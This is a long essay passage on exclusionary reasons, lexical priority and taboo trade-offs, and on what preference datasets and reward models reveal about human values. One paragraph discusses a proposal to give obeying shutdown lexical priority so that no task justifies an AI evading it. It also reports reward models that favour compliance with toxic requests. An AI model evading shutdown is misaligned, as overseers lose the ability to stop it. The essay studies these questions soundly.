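Joseph Raz, who devised the example of the two careers, also gave an account of how one reason can exclude another. A first-order reason counts for or against an action, as the pleasure of a party counts in favour of going. An exclusionary reason is a reason not to act on certain first-order reasons. *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons* (Heuer, 2023) explains how Raz used this idea to describe obligations, which can't be defined simply as strong reasons because some promises are trivial. On Raz's account, a promise to meet a friend for lunch gives you a reason to go and also excludes some of your reasons for staying away, such as feeling tired or being invited to a neighbour's brunch. It does not exclude an elderly relative's urgent need for help, which may come first.

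Excluded reasons still matter, even though they shouldn't affect the choice. In another example, a parent has promised to choose a school purely in the child's interests. A nearby school scores 6 for the child and 4 for the parent, while a distant, expensive one scores 8 and 0. The nearby school has the higher total, 10 to 8, but the promise allows the parent to consider only the child's interests, so the parent should choose the distant school. The fees and the commute are still real burdens, and the parent would have been lucky if the nearby school had also been best for the child. An observer who saw only the choice might conclude that the parent doesn't mind paying.

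Exclusion can also produce cycles. Suppose someone's promise to have lunch with a friend has a weight of 3, helping a cousin move house 4, and brunch with the neighbours 5. The promise excludes the person's own enjoyment but not other people's needs. The person will keep the promise rather than go to brunch, and help the cousin rather than keep the promise. If the friend cancels lunch, they will go to brunch rather than help the cousin. Each option wins one comparison and loses one, so Bradley–Terry gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, although the person always chooses the same way in each. Broome's repair would remove the cycle by treating brunch that breaks a promise as a separate outcome, but an observer would first have to know about the promise.

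Some philosophers reject exclusionary reasons. Daniel Whiting argues that we cannot choose which of our reasons to act on. Noam Gur accepts that there can be reasons about reasons, but denies that it is reasonable to exclude a valid one completely. Gur's objection matters more for measurement because, if he is right, a large enough benefit should sometimes count despite the exclusion, and there may be an amount of benefit that outweighs the value.

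### Is refusing to name a price part of friendship?

Raz made a stronger claim, that part of being a friend is refusing to end the friendship for money and being indignant at the suggestion that one might. On his view, someone who would accept some sum has a different kind of relationship. *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends* (Chang, 2001) examines this claim through the example of a billionaire who offers Chang a million dollars to end a friendship.

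Raz thought that the refusal expresses a belief that friendship and money are incomparable, and he argued for this by elimination. If people thought friendship was worth less than money, or exactly as much, their refusal would make no sense. If they thought it was worth more, they should be glad to buy friends, but they aren't. On this view, people who put money first are incapable of friendship, but they aren't making a mistake.

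Chang replies that incomparability is symmetrical, so it is hard to see how believing that friendship and money are incomparable could express a high regard for friendship in particular. Someone can also judge that a friendship is worth more than a dollar and still be a friend. As for the argument by elimination, Raz himself considered a ranking that puts avoiding a direct exchange first, having the friendship second and having the money third. Someone with this ranking would refuse both to sell a friend and to buy one. Raz conceded that the ranking fits the choices but denied that it represents how people value friendship, and Chang disputes his grounds.

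The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson reached Raz's conclusion with a different argument. She argued that some goods play such different roles in our thinking that there is no point in ranking them. Someone who could save their mother's life only by giving up a friendship would ask what they owe to each person, not whether the life or the friendship is worth more. Chang answers that we can compare two goods without a common unit, and without committing to maximise anything.

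I think Chang's objections defeat the claim about incomparability, but not the claim that friends refuse to name prices for each other. If friends do refuse, a survey that requires a figure will get answers only from people who aren't friends or from friends who aren't answering seriously.

John McDowell went further than Raz. He held that, for a virtuous person, the requirements of virtue silence competing considerations rather than outweigh them. On one reading, this means the virtuous person is not tempted to act otherwise; on a stronger reading, they see no reason at all to do so. On the stronger reading, a parent keeping the promise about schools would not even count the fees as a reason against the expensive one. Baxley, in *The price of virtue*, objects that being virtuous can involve a real loss, and that a wise person recognises it. *Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction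 between Virtue and Self-Control* argues that this concession commits McDowell's critics to more than they want. If virtuous people can justifiably feel bad about what they give up, there is no principled reason why they can't also feel torn. Choices alone reveal little about whether someone feels such a loss, because a person who feels the loss of the million dollars and a person who doesn't will both refuse the money.

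### Lexical priority and infinitely large differences

Lexical priority is the closest formal counterpart to a value that always comes first. It works like alphabetical order, where the second letter of a word matters only when the first letters match. An agent that gives loyalty lexical priority over money compares options by loyalty and uses money only to break ties.

If such an agent chooses only among options with certain outcomes, an ordinary utility scale can still represent its preferences. For example, an option that pays m dollars could score m / (m + 1,000), plus 1 if it involves staying loyal. Every loyal option then scores at least 1, and every betrayal scores less than 1 no matter how much it pays.

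The same numbers fail for lotteries. Staying loyal and getting $1,000 scores 1.5, staying loyal for nothing scores 1, and betrayal for nothing scores 0. An agent that maximised its expected score would therefore accept up to a one-in-three risk of betraying its friend for nothing, in exchange for a chance to stay loyal and get $1,000.

Changing the numbers would not help, because lexical priority violates the continuity axiom. Let A be staying loyal and gaining a dollar, B be staying loyal, and C be betrayal. Continuity requires some lottery between A and C that is exactly as good as B. But the agent prefers A to B, and prefers B to any lottery with a nonzero chance of C, so no probability makes it indifferent. If the utility gap between B and C were a million times the gap between A and B, the agent would still accept the lottery once the chance of C fell below about one in a million.

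Ordinary numbers have the Archimedean property, meaning that enough copies of any positive number, however small, add up to more than any other number. Non-Archimedean utilities drop this property, so one difference in utility can be infinitely larger than another. In the lexicographic version, each option gets a list of numbers, and later entries matter only when the earlier ones tie. If the first entry is the probability of staying loyal and the second is money, (1, $0) ranks above (0.999999, $1 million).

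Benavoli and colleagues propose this structure for AI systems that people need to be able to shut down. If obeying a shutdown instruction has lexical priority over the system's task, no task is valuable enough to justify evading the instruction, whereas a sufficiently valuable task could outweigh a finite penalty for evasion.

Under lexical priority, even a tiny difference in the first entry decides the choice. Two real plans almost never carry exactly the same chance of betrayal, so an agent that compares those chances first will hardly ever consider money. It would give up $1 million to reduce the chance of betrayal by one in a trillion. We can avoid this problem by applying the priority only to what the agent knowingly does, but then it is a restriction on actions and no longer a way of valuing outcomes.

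Lexical priority may also be too strong to describe what people value. Chang gives the example of a distant, slightly uncomfortable friendship with the local butcher, which has some value but is not worth more than a million dollars. She suggests that a particular friendship is "emphatically" better than a sum of money if it is better than that sum and any larger one. A close friendship could meet this standard even though the one with the butcher does not. The philosopher James Griffin makes a related proposal, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that enough of one value outranks any amount of another, although a little of it may not.

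| How betrayal enters the choice | Would enough money change the answer? | Would the agent take a one-in-a-billion risk of betrayal for $1,000? | Does the refused money still count as a loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low utility | Yes | Yes, unless the utility is extremely low | Yes |
| Lexical priority over outcomes | No | No | Yes |
| Exclusionary reason | Not if it excludes money | Depends on whether it covers risks | Yes |
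| Silencing, on the stronger reading | No | Depends on whether virtue forbids the risk | No |

### How people respond to taboo trade-offs

In 1997 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca studied what they called protected values, which people refuse to trade for others, especially for money. Their questionnaires asked about acts such as destroying natural forests. People who rejected any trade-off also tended to say that the amount of harm made no difference, to feel angry at the idea of trading, and to deny that a trade-off was necessary. Indifference to the amount is hard to explain if people are reporting a very large loss, since a larger harm should then be worse. Baron and Spranca suggested that protected values come from rules about what one may do. A rule against taking part in the destruction of forests is broken whether the forest is large or small. But people gave up nothing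 by rejecting a trade-off on a questionnaire, so their answers are weak evidence about what they would do if a real benefit were at stake.

In 2000, Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied how people judge those who make such trades. Participants read about a hospital administrator who could either pay for a liver transplant to save a boy or spend the million dollars on the hospital's other needs. In another version, the administrator had one liver and two dying boys. Participants thought less of an administrator who deliberated for a long time between a boy and money, even if he saved the boy, but more of one who deliberated for a long time between the two boys. So people can disapprove of someone for weighing an option, apart from what that person chooses. A labeler who expects such disapproval has a reason to answer quickly or refuse the question, whatever their private valuation.

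The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a 2001 study by Jane Beattie and Sema Barlas, who compared choices among ordinary goods, money, and things that people can't transfer or that lose value when sold, such as friendship. Participants tended to choose the last kind over the other two, and they found choices between it and money the easiest. Beattie and Barlas inferred that people follow a rule in these cases instead of calculating a trade-off. But a very large difference in utility would also make the choice easy, so ease doesn't distinguish the two explanations. If following a rule is quick, a method such as ResponseRank could also wrongly treat a refusal by rule as an especially strong preference.

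### Does accepting a risk reveal a hidden price?

Economists often reply that people trade these values all the time without admitting it. Chang recounts several of Raz's examples. Most people would refuse a lump sum to be exposed to a known carcinogen, but many accept a higher wage for a job that exposes them to one. Most would not take cash to let someone die, but they would spend only a limited amount to save a sailor trapped in a sunken submarine. People also move away from their friends for better-paid work.

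If a worker accepts an extra one-in-10,000 chance of death for $500, dividing the payment by the risk gives a price of $5 million per death, though this does not mean the worker would accept certain death for that amount. If the worker understood the risk and took it only for the money, avoiding death does not have lexical priority over money for them.

The choice is much weaker evidence that the worker has a price for a direct exchange. If a single hidden price explained people's choices, the way the exchange was arranged should not matter. Researchers could test this by offering people the same extra risk for the same amount of money, once as part of a wage and once as a lump sum. If people accept the wage and refuse the lump sum, as Raz expected, no single price fits both answers. The ranking that Raz considered and rejected would fit both, because it counts a direct exchange as a bad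 outcome in itself. But putting that ranking on an interval scale requires knowing how bad a direct exchange is, and if people refuse every direct exchange, that estimate again has no upper limit.

A hospital with a fixed budget has to leave some treatments unfunded, so its decisions imply an exchange rate between lives and money. But scarcity forces the hospital to make that trade, whereas someone who is offered money for a friend can refuse. The rate people adopt when they are forced to trade is not evidence that they would accept it if they could refuse.

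### Options the chooser never had

An observer can also infer the wrong preferences by misjudging which options a person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive, brightly packaged bag of peanuts. The shop also has a cheaper bag with more peanuts, but the shopper doesn't notice it because its packaging is dull. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both bags will infer that the shopper likes bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

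Suppose the robot starts out thinking the shopper is equally likely to prefer the bright bag or the dull one, and expects shoppers to pick the bag they prefer 90% of the time. After one purchase of the bright bag, it will be 90% sure that the shopper prefers it, and after three, 99.9% sure. If it had known that the shopper saw only one bag, it would have stayed at 50%.

Freedman and colleagues ran simulations on four small grids containing lava and a goal to find out which mistakes do the most damage. A simulated person demonstrated the best path from a limited set. A robot then inferred the person's rewards, once using the correct set of paths and once using a wrong one. The regret is the true reward the robot lost by using the wrong set. For comparison, reaching the goal was worth 2.

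| Could the person choose the best path in either set? | The robot's mistake about the person's options | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Left out some real options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Added options the person didn't have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Both | −0.001 |
| No | Added options the person didn't have | 0.228 |
| No | Both | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so a typical mistake did not change the robot's behaviour. The average in the last row is high because of a few very large regrets, the worst of which was 24.7. Regrets this large can occur because the path the person chose may be the worst one in the set of paths the robot assumes were available. In one example, the person had only two paths, both bad, and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set wrongly included several shorter paths with less lava and omitted the other bad one, so the robot inferred that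 the person wanted long paths and lava.

Freedman and colleagues prove that if a person would make the same choice from either of two sets, swapping the real set with the assumed one reverses the sign of the regret. This is why the first two rows mirror each other. When both arrangements are equally likely, the average regret is zero.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options, which makes the worst kind of mistake less likely. This seems sensible for robots watching demonstrations, but it would not have helped in the peanut example, where the robot's mistake was to include an option that the shopper had not noticed. Most of the simulations also used randomly chosen sets of options, whereas real oversights follow patterns. In one further test, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, the robot didn't know this, and the regret was 0.666.

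An excluded option can mislead an observer in much the same way. If a vegetarian orders lentils from a menu that also includes steak, we can't infer from the order how they think steak tastes. We could correct the inference about taste by leaving steak off the assumed menu. But unlike the shopper who missed a bag of peanuts, the vegetarian has a reason for passing over the steak, and an assistant that plans their meals needs to know that reason.

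### What forced choices do to a refusal

When annotators must choose one of two responses, they may have to rank responses they would rule out entirely. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to poison someone. The chatbot could decline, give well-written instructions or give badly written ones. Annotators would reject both sets of instructions, but when asked to compare the two, they choose the well-written one 95% of the time. They also choose declining over the badly written instructions 95% of the time, and the other 5% are careless clicks. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these comparisons scores both declining and the well-written instructions 2.94 above the badly written ones. It therefore predicts that people would choose the well-written poisoning instructions over declining half the time.

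Direct comparisons between declining and the well-written instructions would mostly correct this. If people choose declining in 95% of those as well, and the three pairs appear equally often, the best-fitting scores predict that they choose it 91% of the time. The danger is greatest when both responses are unacceptable and annotators seldom compare either with an acceptable one.

Sometimes the chooser refuses to choose between the options. Suppose researchers ask the same question 100 times, and the chooser declines to answer 90 times, picks A eight times and picks B twice. If the researchers drop the refusals, A wins 80% of the comparisons and leads by 1.39 in log-odds. If they count each refusal as half a win for both options, A wins 53% and leads by only 0.12. Repeating the question until the chooser answers could produce almost any figure, and readers can't tell from any of these scores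 that the chooser usually refused.

Researchers do better to treat a refusal as a separate answer and find out what it means. They can ask whether A, B or both are unacceptable, or they can improve one option by a large amount. In the earlier example, a big enough raise settled the choice between law and music, but no raise makes an excluded option acceptable. This test covers only the raises that researchers offer.

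### Combining constraints with a utility scale

One repair is for the system to first remove the options it must not choose, then rank only the rest on a utility scale. Refusals at every price help identify which options to exclude, and comparisons among the permitted options set the scale. Because betrayal is already excluded, the scale no longer needs an enormous gap to keep it at the bottom.

Wang describes a standard design for self-driving cars in which the planner gives each path weighted scores for safety, comfort, progress and other goals, then picks the path with the best total. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios. Enough extra comfort or progress can therefore compensate for a little more danger. A planner with a constraint would instead discard every path whose chance of a collision exceeded some limit, then weigh comfort against progress among the remaining paths.

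Someone still has to choose the limit, and a stricter one may make journeys slower, so people still trade safety against time when they write the rule. That may be the best time to do it, since people can debate a stated limit more easily than a weight hidden in a sum. In training, one common way to enforce a limit is to penalise violations and raise the penalty until the system stays within the limit. The penalty is finite, but its size comes from the limit people chose, not from their pairwise comparisons.

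A constraint can also forbid every option. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, a mother must choose which of her two children will be spared, or both will be killed. A system needs a separate rule for such cases, and forced comparisons between forbidden options could help people write one. Those comparisons should be kept out of the data for the main scale. Otherwise, the system could be rewarded for giving the better of two forbidden responses when it could have declined.

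Removing options doesn't capture everything Raz meant by exclusion, either. The parent who made the promise about schools may still choose the cheap local one if it is best for the child, so it should stay on the list. The promise excludes the parent's own interests from the decision, which we can represent by scoring every school only by how good it is for the child. Promises also have exceptions, such as when the relative urgently needs help. A developer who writes a constraint has to decide which considerations can override it, and a record of past choices will seldom include enough emergencies to show when people make exceptions.

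## What can be read from the preference data used to train AI systems?

Developers who want to know what people value, and when people make exceptions, often have little evidence besides records of past choices. A typical record in a preference dataset contains a prompt, two language model responses and a label showing which response someone preferred, but not the person's reason.

Preference datasets come in different formats. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) describes two that also record who the users are. In PRISM, people rate responses from 1 to 100, while in Community Alignment they pick the best of four. Rating four responses puts all six possible pairs in order, apart from ties. Picking the best gives only three comparisons, because it doesn't show how the person would rank the other three. People sometimes add written comments, which cover a whole conversation in PRISM and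 a single comparison in Community Alignment. In some other datasets, AI models supply the judgements instead of people. UltraFeedback, which Liu and colleagues list among the widely used datasets, uses AI judgements because they are cheaper.

These records are hard to interpret mainly because two responses usually differ in many ways at once. Suppose someone asks when the Berlin Wall fell. One response is "1988", and the other is "The Berlin Wall fell on 9 November 1989, when East Germany opened its border crossings". The person chooses the second, which is accurate but also longer and more specific. They could have chosen it for any of these reasons.

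More records won't separate the effects of two differences that always occur together. Suppose that in 100 pairs the accurate response is also the longer one, and people choose it 90 times. A Bradley–Terry model with one bonus for accuracy and another for length fits these choices best when the bonuses add up to ln 9, or about 2.20, however that total is split between them.

| Bonus for accuracy | Bonus for length | Predicted wins when the accurate response is longer | Predicted wins when the accurate response is shorter |
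|---|---|---|---|
| 2.20 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1.10 | 1.10 | 90% | 50% |
| 0 | 2.20 | 90% | 10% |

To tell whether raters preferred accuracy or length, we need pairs in which the accurate response is shorter. Without them, a system could learn to write long answers whether or not they are true.

People often resolve this kind of ambiguity with background knowledge. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. We assume the student liked Brown's small classes, not that its name comes first alphabetically. A standard reward model has no such assumption built in.

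The most plausible explanation for a preference can be wrong. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) discuss an example from HelpSteer2, a dataset that includes annotators' reasons. A user had written, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response apologised for not speaking the language and asked the user to rephrase in English. The annotator preferred a longer response, which repeated the two strange words and asked what they meant. The annotator found the first response a little snarky and the second more considerate, although the obvious guess is that they wanted more detail.

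Researchers have tried four main ways to work out what lies behind the labels.

| Method | Input | Output | Typical check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming features | Pairs of responses and their labels | Features that go with winning or losing | Predict new choices, or compare with people's own explanations |
| Writing principles | Pairs of responses and their labels | A short list of rules | See whether a language model using the rules reproduces new labels |
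| Probing a reward model | A trained reward model | Its highest- and lowest-scoring responses | Compare with people's rankings |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | A language model's outputs before and after training | An estimate of the reward used in training | Compare with the actual reward, where researchers know it |

### Naming the features behind choices

The simplest approach is to ask a language model why each response won. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) did this in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* for 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena). GPT-4o listed possible reasons for each choice, producing 4,469 distinct phrases, and then grouped the phrases into 230 categories. The researchers kept the 21 categories that applied to at least 1% of choices. Clarity applied to 48% of choices, thoroughness to 39%, accuracy to 29% and conciseness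 to 15%.

These 21 categories cover more than 89% of the phrases. This figure only measures how well the categories summarise GPT-4o's explanations, which could be just as easy to summarise if they were wrong. Vodrahalli and colleagues instead describe it as 89% of the variation in preferences across individuals.

To check the explanations, 50 people each looked at 20 comparisons, with the winner marked, and selected likely reasons from a list of six. They selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other reason(s)" about 8% of the time. But they were explaining someone else's choices, so if shown the "flurk" example, they could easily have made the same wrong guess about detail.

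Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, start from differences between responses instead of guesses about reasons. Their method has several steps:

1. Convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each difference by combining a few features from a list of 32. It uses about four features per pair.
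3. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strong, and have it write a description, such as "uses emojis".
4. Have another model apply the description to 300 new pairs, and drop the feature if the results don't match its values.
5. Use logistic regression to estimate how each feature changes a response's chance of winning, holding length constant.

The first four steps don't use the labels, so they show which preferences a dataset could measure. If both responses in every pair are equally polite, no labels can show whether people value politeness. Participants in PRISM and Community Alignment got the same instructions for starting conversations about values, but the responses in the two datasets vary in different ways. The PRISM responses come from 21 language models and vary mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. The Community Alignment responses come from one model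 that researchers prompted to express diverse values, so they vary more in content, such as whether they discuss environmental issues.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. They measured predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen winner gets a higher score than a randomly chosen loser, so guessing gives 0.5. The features averaged an AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for an ordinary reward model, so they achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

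| Dataset | Feature of a response | Change in predicted win rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists or bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF, an early dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't express an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
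| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

In many of the LMArena pairs where the refusal feature is strong, one response correctly refuses a toxic request and the other complies, and people usually vote for the one that complies. Movva and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 comparisons where the feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the original labels got 8.9% of safety tests right, compared with 25% for guessing. One trained on the swapped labels got 46.2% right, with no measurable loss on other skills. This is good evidence that a reward model learns from the feature, whatever led people to vote as they did.

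Wojtowicz and colleagues use named features for a different problem, learning one person's preferences from very few choices. Their embeddings contain 4,096 numbers, so 20 choices leave most of the weights on those numbers undetermined. They had a language model suggest reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condense the reasons into ten dimensions. For films, these included emotional depth and humour. The language model then judged which of two options ranked higher on each dimension, and a Bradley–Terry model turned these judgements into scores. The researchers used regression to find the direction in the embedding that best predicted the scores on each dimension. They could then describe a person's preferences with only ten weights, one for each dimension.

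Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this in two experiments, one with 450 people choosing between actions in moral dilemmas and another with 449 people choosing between films. Among participants who gave only choices, the ten named dimensions predicted held-out choices better than ten random directions did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Random directions are a weak comparison, though. They also tried the ten unnamed directions along which the options varied most, which predicted film choices about as well as the named dimensions but did worse on dilemmas. So for films, the improvement over random directions isn't evidence that people cared about the named qualities.

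It's also unclear how well the approach would work on the data used for RLHF. Wojtowicz and colleagues found 15 dimensions for language-model responses, including conciseness and clarity, but these captured only 6% of the variation between responses. They did not test these dimensions on people.

### Compressing a dataset into written principles

Constitutional AI is a training method in which a language model judges responses by a written list of principles, called a constitution. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses this process by starting with people's choices and searching for a short list of principles that would let a language model reproduce as many of those choices as possible.

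One method uses a language model to suggest principles that would explain the choice in each labelled pair. The method then groups similar principles and keeps one at random from each group. The model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, either picking a response or marking the principle as irrelevant. The method discards principles that apply to less than 10% of the data and ranks the rest by correct picks minus incorrect ones. A principle that is right 30 times and wrong 10 times therefore ranks above one that is right 15 times and never wrong, so the list can favour broad principles over reliable ones.

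Findeis and colleagues tested the method on AlpacaEval, a dataset of 648 comparisons. They used 65 comparisons to find the principles and another 65 to test them, and repeated this with six random samples. With the original labels, GPT-4o did about as well using the principles as it did when simply asked for the better response. This result is weak evidence about the principles, since GPT-4o already agreed with most of the labels.

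Reversing every label made the test harder. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels when asked to pick the better response without principles, and with 66% when it used principles found from reversed labels. With all 648 comparisons, half used to find the principles and half to test them, agreement was 34% without the principles and 61% with them. The principles must therefore contain information about the labels. But GPT-3.5, using the same principles, did no better than guessing on the reversed labels. The effect of the principles depends on which model applies them, so agreement measures both the principles and the model's ability to follow them.

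Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that different constitutions can fit the same data. In the Berlin Wall example, "choose the accurate response" and "choose the longer response" would agree with the labels equally often. Inverse Constitutional AI can also miss important patterns. Movva and colleagues report that it missed the votes for unsafe responses on LMArena, and that their own features included more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences.

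Bell and colleagues tried to improve the method by using annotators' written reasons for their choices. They took five principles from the reasons in HelpSteer2 and five from PRISM participants' statements about how AI systems should behave in general. When 51 people compared the resulting constitution with one inferred from choices alone, 41 preferred the new one for personal use. Another 50 people rated individual principles from both constitutions without knowing which constitution each came from. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the two constitutions in personal agreement, or on six of seven qualities such as clarity.

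The new constitution also contained the five general principles, so the 41-to-10 result doesn't show that annotators' reasons improve a constitution. All 70 comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new constitution, and these themes are much more common in the general statements. Words related to fairness appear in 11.5% of the PRISM statements but only 0.7% of the HelpSteer2 reasons. Bell and colleagues argue that comparisons miss some values because modern language models already respect them. If neither response is unfair, an annotator has no reason to mention fairness.

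### Finding what a reward model scores highest and lowest

Another approach is to examine the reward model that a dataset produced. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score answers to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" For each model, the answers were all the tokens (words or parts of words) in its vocabulary, about 128,000 for some models and 256,000 for others. All the answers had the same prompt, so the unknown constant for each prompt could not affect their order.

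One reward model with two billion parameters gave "LOVE" a score of 4.56, and "wonder" and "HOPE" were also near the top. Words for murder and rape were near the bottom, but so were "blacks" and "pathologist", which both scored −9.25, close to "killers" at −9.31. Christian and colleagues found that reward models systematically gave low scores to words for several identity groups. They suggest that this may be a side effect of training for harmlessness. If those words appear mostly in offensive responses, a reward model can learn to give low scores to the words themselves.

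The ten reward models often disagreed, even when the same developer had made them, so one model's ranking is weak evidence about what people value. The models also tended to overvalue common tokens and to distinguish more finely among positive words than among negative ones, though a negatively worded prompt reversed the second pattern. People's judgements also depend on how a question is framed, but that does not show that the reward models learned this from the annotators.

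Christian and colleagues checked the scores against EloEverything, a site where volunteers compare people, things and ideas from Wikipedia, and found some agreement. Single tokens are very different from the full responses used in training, so an odd score might not affect ordinary conversations. The researchers found similar biases in longer sequences of tokens, but an automated search had selected those sequences for their extreme scores, so they are not typical responses either.

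### Working backwards from a trained language model

When neither the data nor the reward model is public, researchers may still be able to estimate the reward from the finished system's behaviour. This is inverse reinforcement learning applied to a language model instead of a person. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested it on models whose reward they knew. They trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to produce less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward.

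They then paired non-toxic outputs from each trained model with toxic outputs from the same model before training. They fitted a new reward function to score the non-toxic outputs higher, with a larger penalty for ranking a pair the wrong way round, and compared it with the original reward function.

In a toy version with 500 short sentences, the recovered reward separated toxic from non-toxic sentences fairly well, with a precision of 0.75 (the share of flagged items that belong to the target class) and a recall of 0.90 (the share of that class that gets flagged). It was worse at reproducing the original order, with a rank correlation of 0.40, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. In larger tests, the recovered rewards classified text with 84.2% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger.

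These accuracies were slightly higher than the original reward's. A perfect copy of the original reward would make the same mistakes and have exactly the same accuracy, so agreement with human labels is the wrong test of whether the method recovered the reward used in training.

The pairs also made the task easier. Because every pair contained a non-toxic output and a toxic one, the method could have learned to detect toxicity from the pairs even if RLHF had trained the model for something else. An auditor who didn't know the purpose of the training couldn't choose pairs this way. A useful control would apply the method to a model trained for another goal and check whether the method still "recovered" a reward for avoiding toxicity.

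Even with better pairs, many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, as the earlier theorems showed. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) try to reduce this ambiguity by concentrating on pairs that the recovered reward ranks wrongly or almost equally. They add a second component to the reward, train it only on these pairs and require a larger reward gap between the two outputs. They report that results then vary less between runs, and that RLHF with the recovered rewards reduces toxicity nearly as much as RLHF with the original reward.

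Patel and colleagues prove that the extra requirements leave a smaller set of possible reward functions, but the requirements can exclude a reward function without excluding the ranking it represents. Suppose a reward function ranks a difficult pair correctly with a gap of 0.1, and the new rule requires a gap of 1. Multiplying every reward by 10 satisfies the rule without changing the order of any outputs. Any practical benefit must therefore come from how training uses the difficult pairs, so the experiments matter more than the theorem.

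### Does a predictive feature show what people value?

A correct statistic about preference data can easily lead to a wrong conclusion about annotators' values. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 percentage points lower. The annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant advice, since Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the prompt. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, because 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to mark down environmental advice when someone asks for it.

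Holding other features constant helps only if researchers have measured the right ones. The regression controlled for length, but not for relevance to the prompt. Movva and colleagues say that their features may not be the causes of people's choices. A better test would compare two versions of a response that differ only in whether they mention sustainability, using some prompts where sustainability is relevant and some where it isn't.

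Labels also depend on what annotators think their task is. Christian and colleagues note that developers write guidelines for what counts as helpful, harmless or honest, which crowdworkers then interpret. An annotator may choose a refusal because the guidelines require it, even if they would have preferred an answer as a user. HH-RLHF annotators tended to favour refusing unethical requests, while LMArena users voted against refusals. But the datasets also differ in people, prompts and responses, so the contrast doesn't show that the groups have different values. To isolate the effect of instructions, researchers could randomly assign different guidelines to people judging the same pairs.

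A reward model's scores can also come from the language model it was built from. This could explain why reward models overvalue common tokens, since annotators are unlikely to have preferred words just because they were common. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) includes a check for what new data add to an existing reward model. It finds a direction in the model's internal representation that represents a group of users' preferences, and measures how closely that direction matches each of eleven named concepts. It then removes the part of the direction shared with the existing model's scoring layer and measures again. If a match with politeness disappeared, the new choices would provide no separate evidence that politeness mattered, although the users might still value it.

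The same check compares each match with 10,000 random directions to guard against matches that arise by chance. This test is easy to pass because random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. A cosine similarity of only 0.05, where 1 is a perfect match, would exceed more than 99% of random results. A concept label can therefore be statistically significant and still describe very little of the direction.

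An explanation should also hold for a new sample of data. Findeis and colleagues ran their method on six random samples and found that agreement was fairly stable, but the principles could still have changed between samples. On data like the Berlin Wall example, one run could produce a rule about accuracy and another a rule about length, and both could get the same score. Resampling those pairs wouldn't show which rule was right, because length and accuracy would be correlated in every sample.

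Resampling should include new annotators as well as new comparisons. In Community Alignment, annotators on average preferred bullet points to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% had the opposite preference. The weight on this feature varied between annotators with a standard deviation of 0.42. With ten annotators, the average weight would have a standard error of at least 0.42 / √10, or about 0.13, however many comparisons each person made. A model can also predict the overall average correctly and still be wrong about every group. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a hypothetical case in which 80% of one group and 20% of another choose an option. The model predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second, but its overall figure of 50% is correct.

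The most direct check is to ask the people who made the choices. Movva and colleagues compared their features with annotators' written explanations for 5,000 Community Alignment pairs. A language model judged that the explanation matched at least one of the pair's four active features in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. The features therefore capture some of what annotators mention, but many of the matches could be accidental. The explanations are also an imperfect standard, because they are often brief and people may not know why they chose as they did.

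Wojtowicz and colleagues let people correct the inferences as they made choices. After each choice, some participants saw three statements about their preferences and could confirm or remove each one. Others could adjust each statement on a five-point scale from "skip" to "love".

| Type of correction | Change in accuracy for dilemmas, in percentage points | Change in accuracy for films, in percentage points |
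|---|---|---|
| Confirm or remove | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Adjust on a scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

In all four cases, participants preferred the profiles that used their corrections, including the case where the corrections did not improve predictions. They may have liked a profile because they had helped to write it, or because it described the films they wanted to enjoy instead of the ones they chose. The corrected profile may also have been right about their tastes, and their 20 choices too noisy to show it. The more accurate predictor is probably the better guide for recommending a film. But a person's rejection of a label is evidence that it doesn't describe what they value, even if it predicts their choices.

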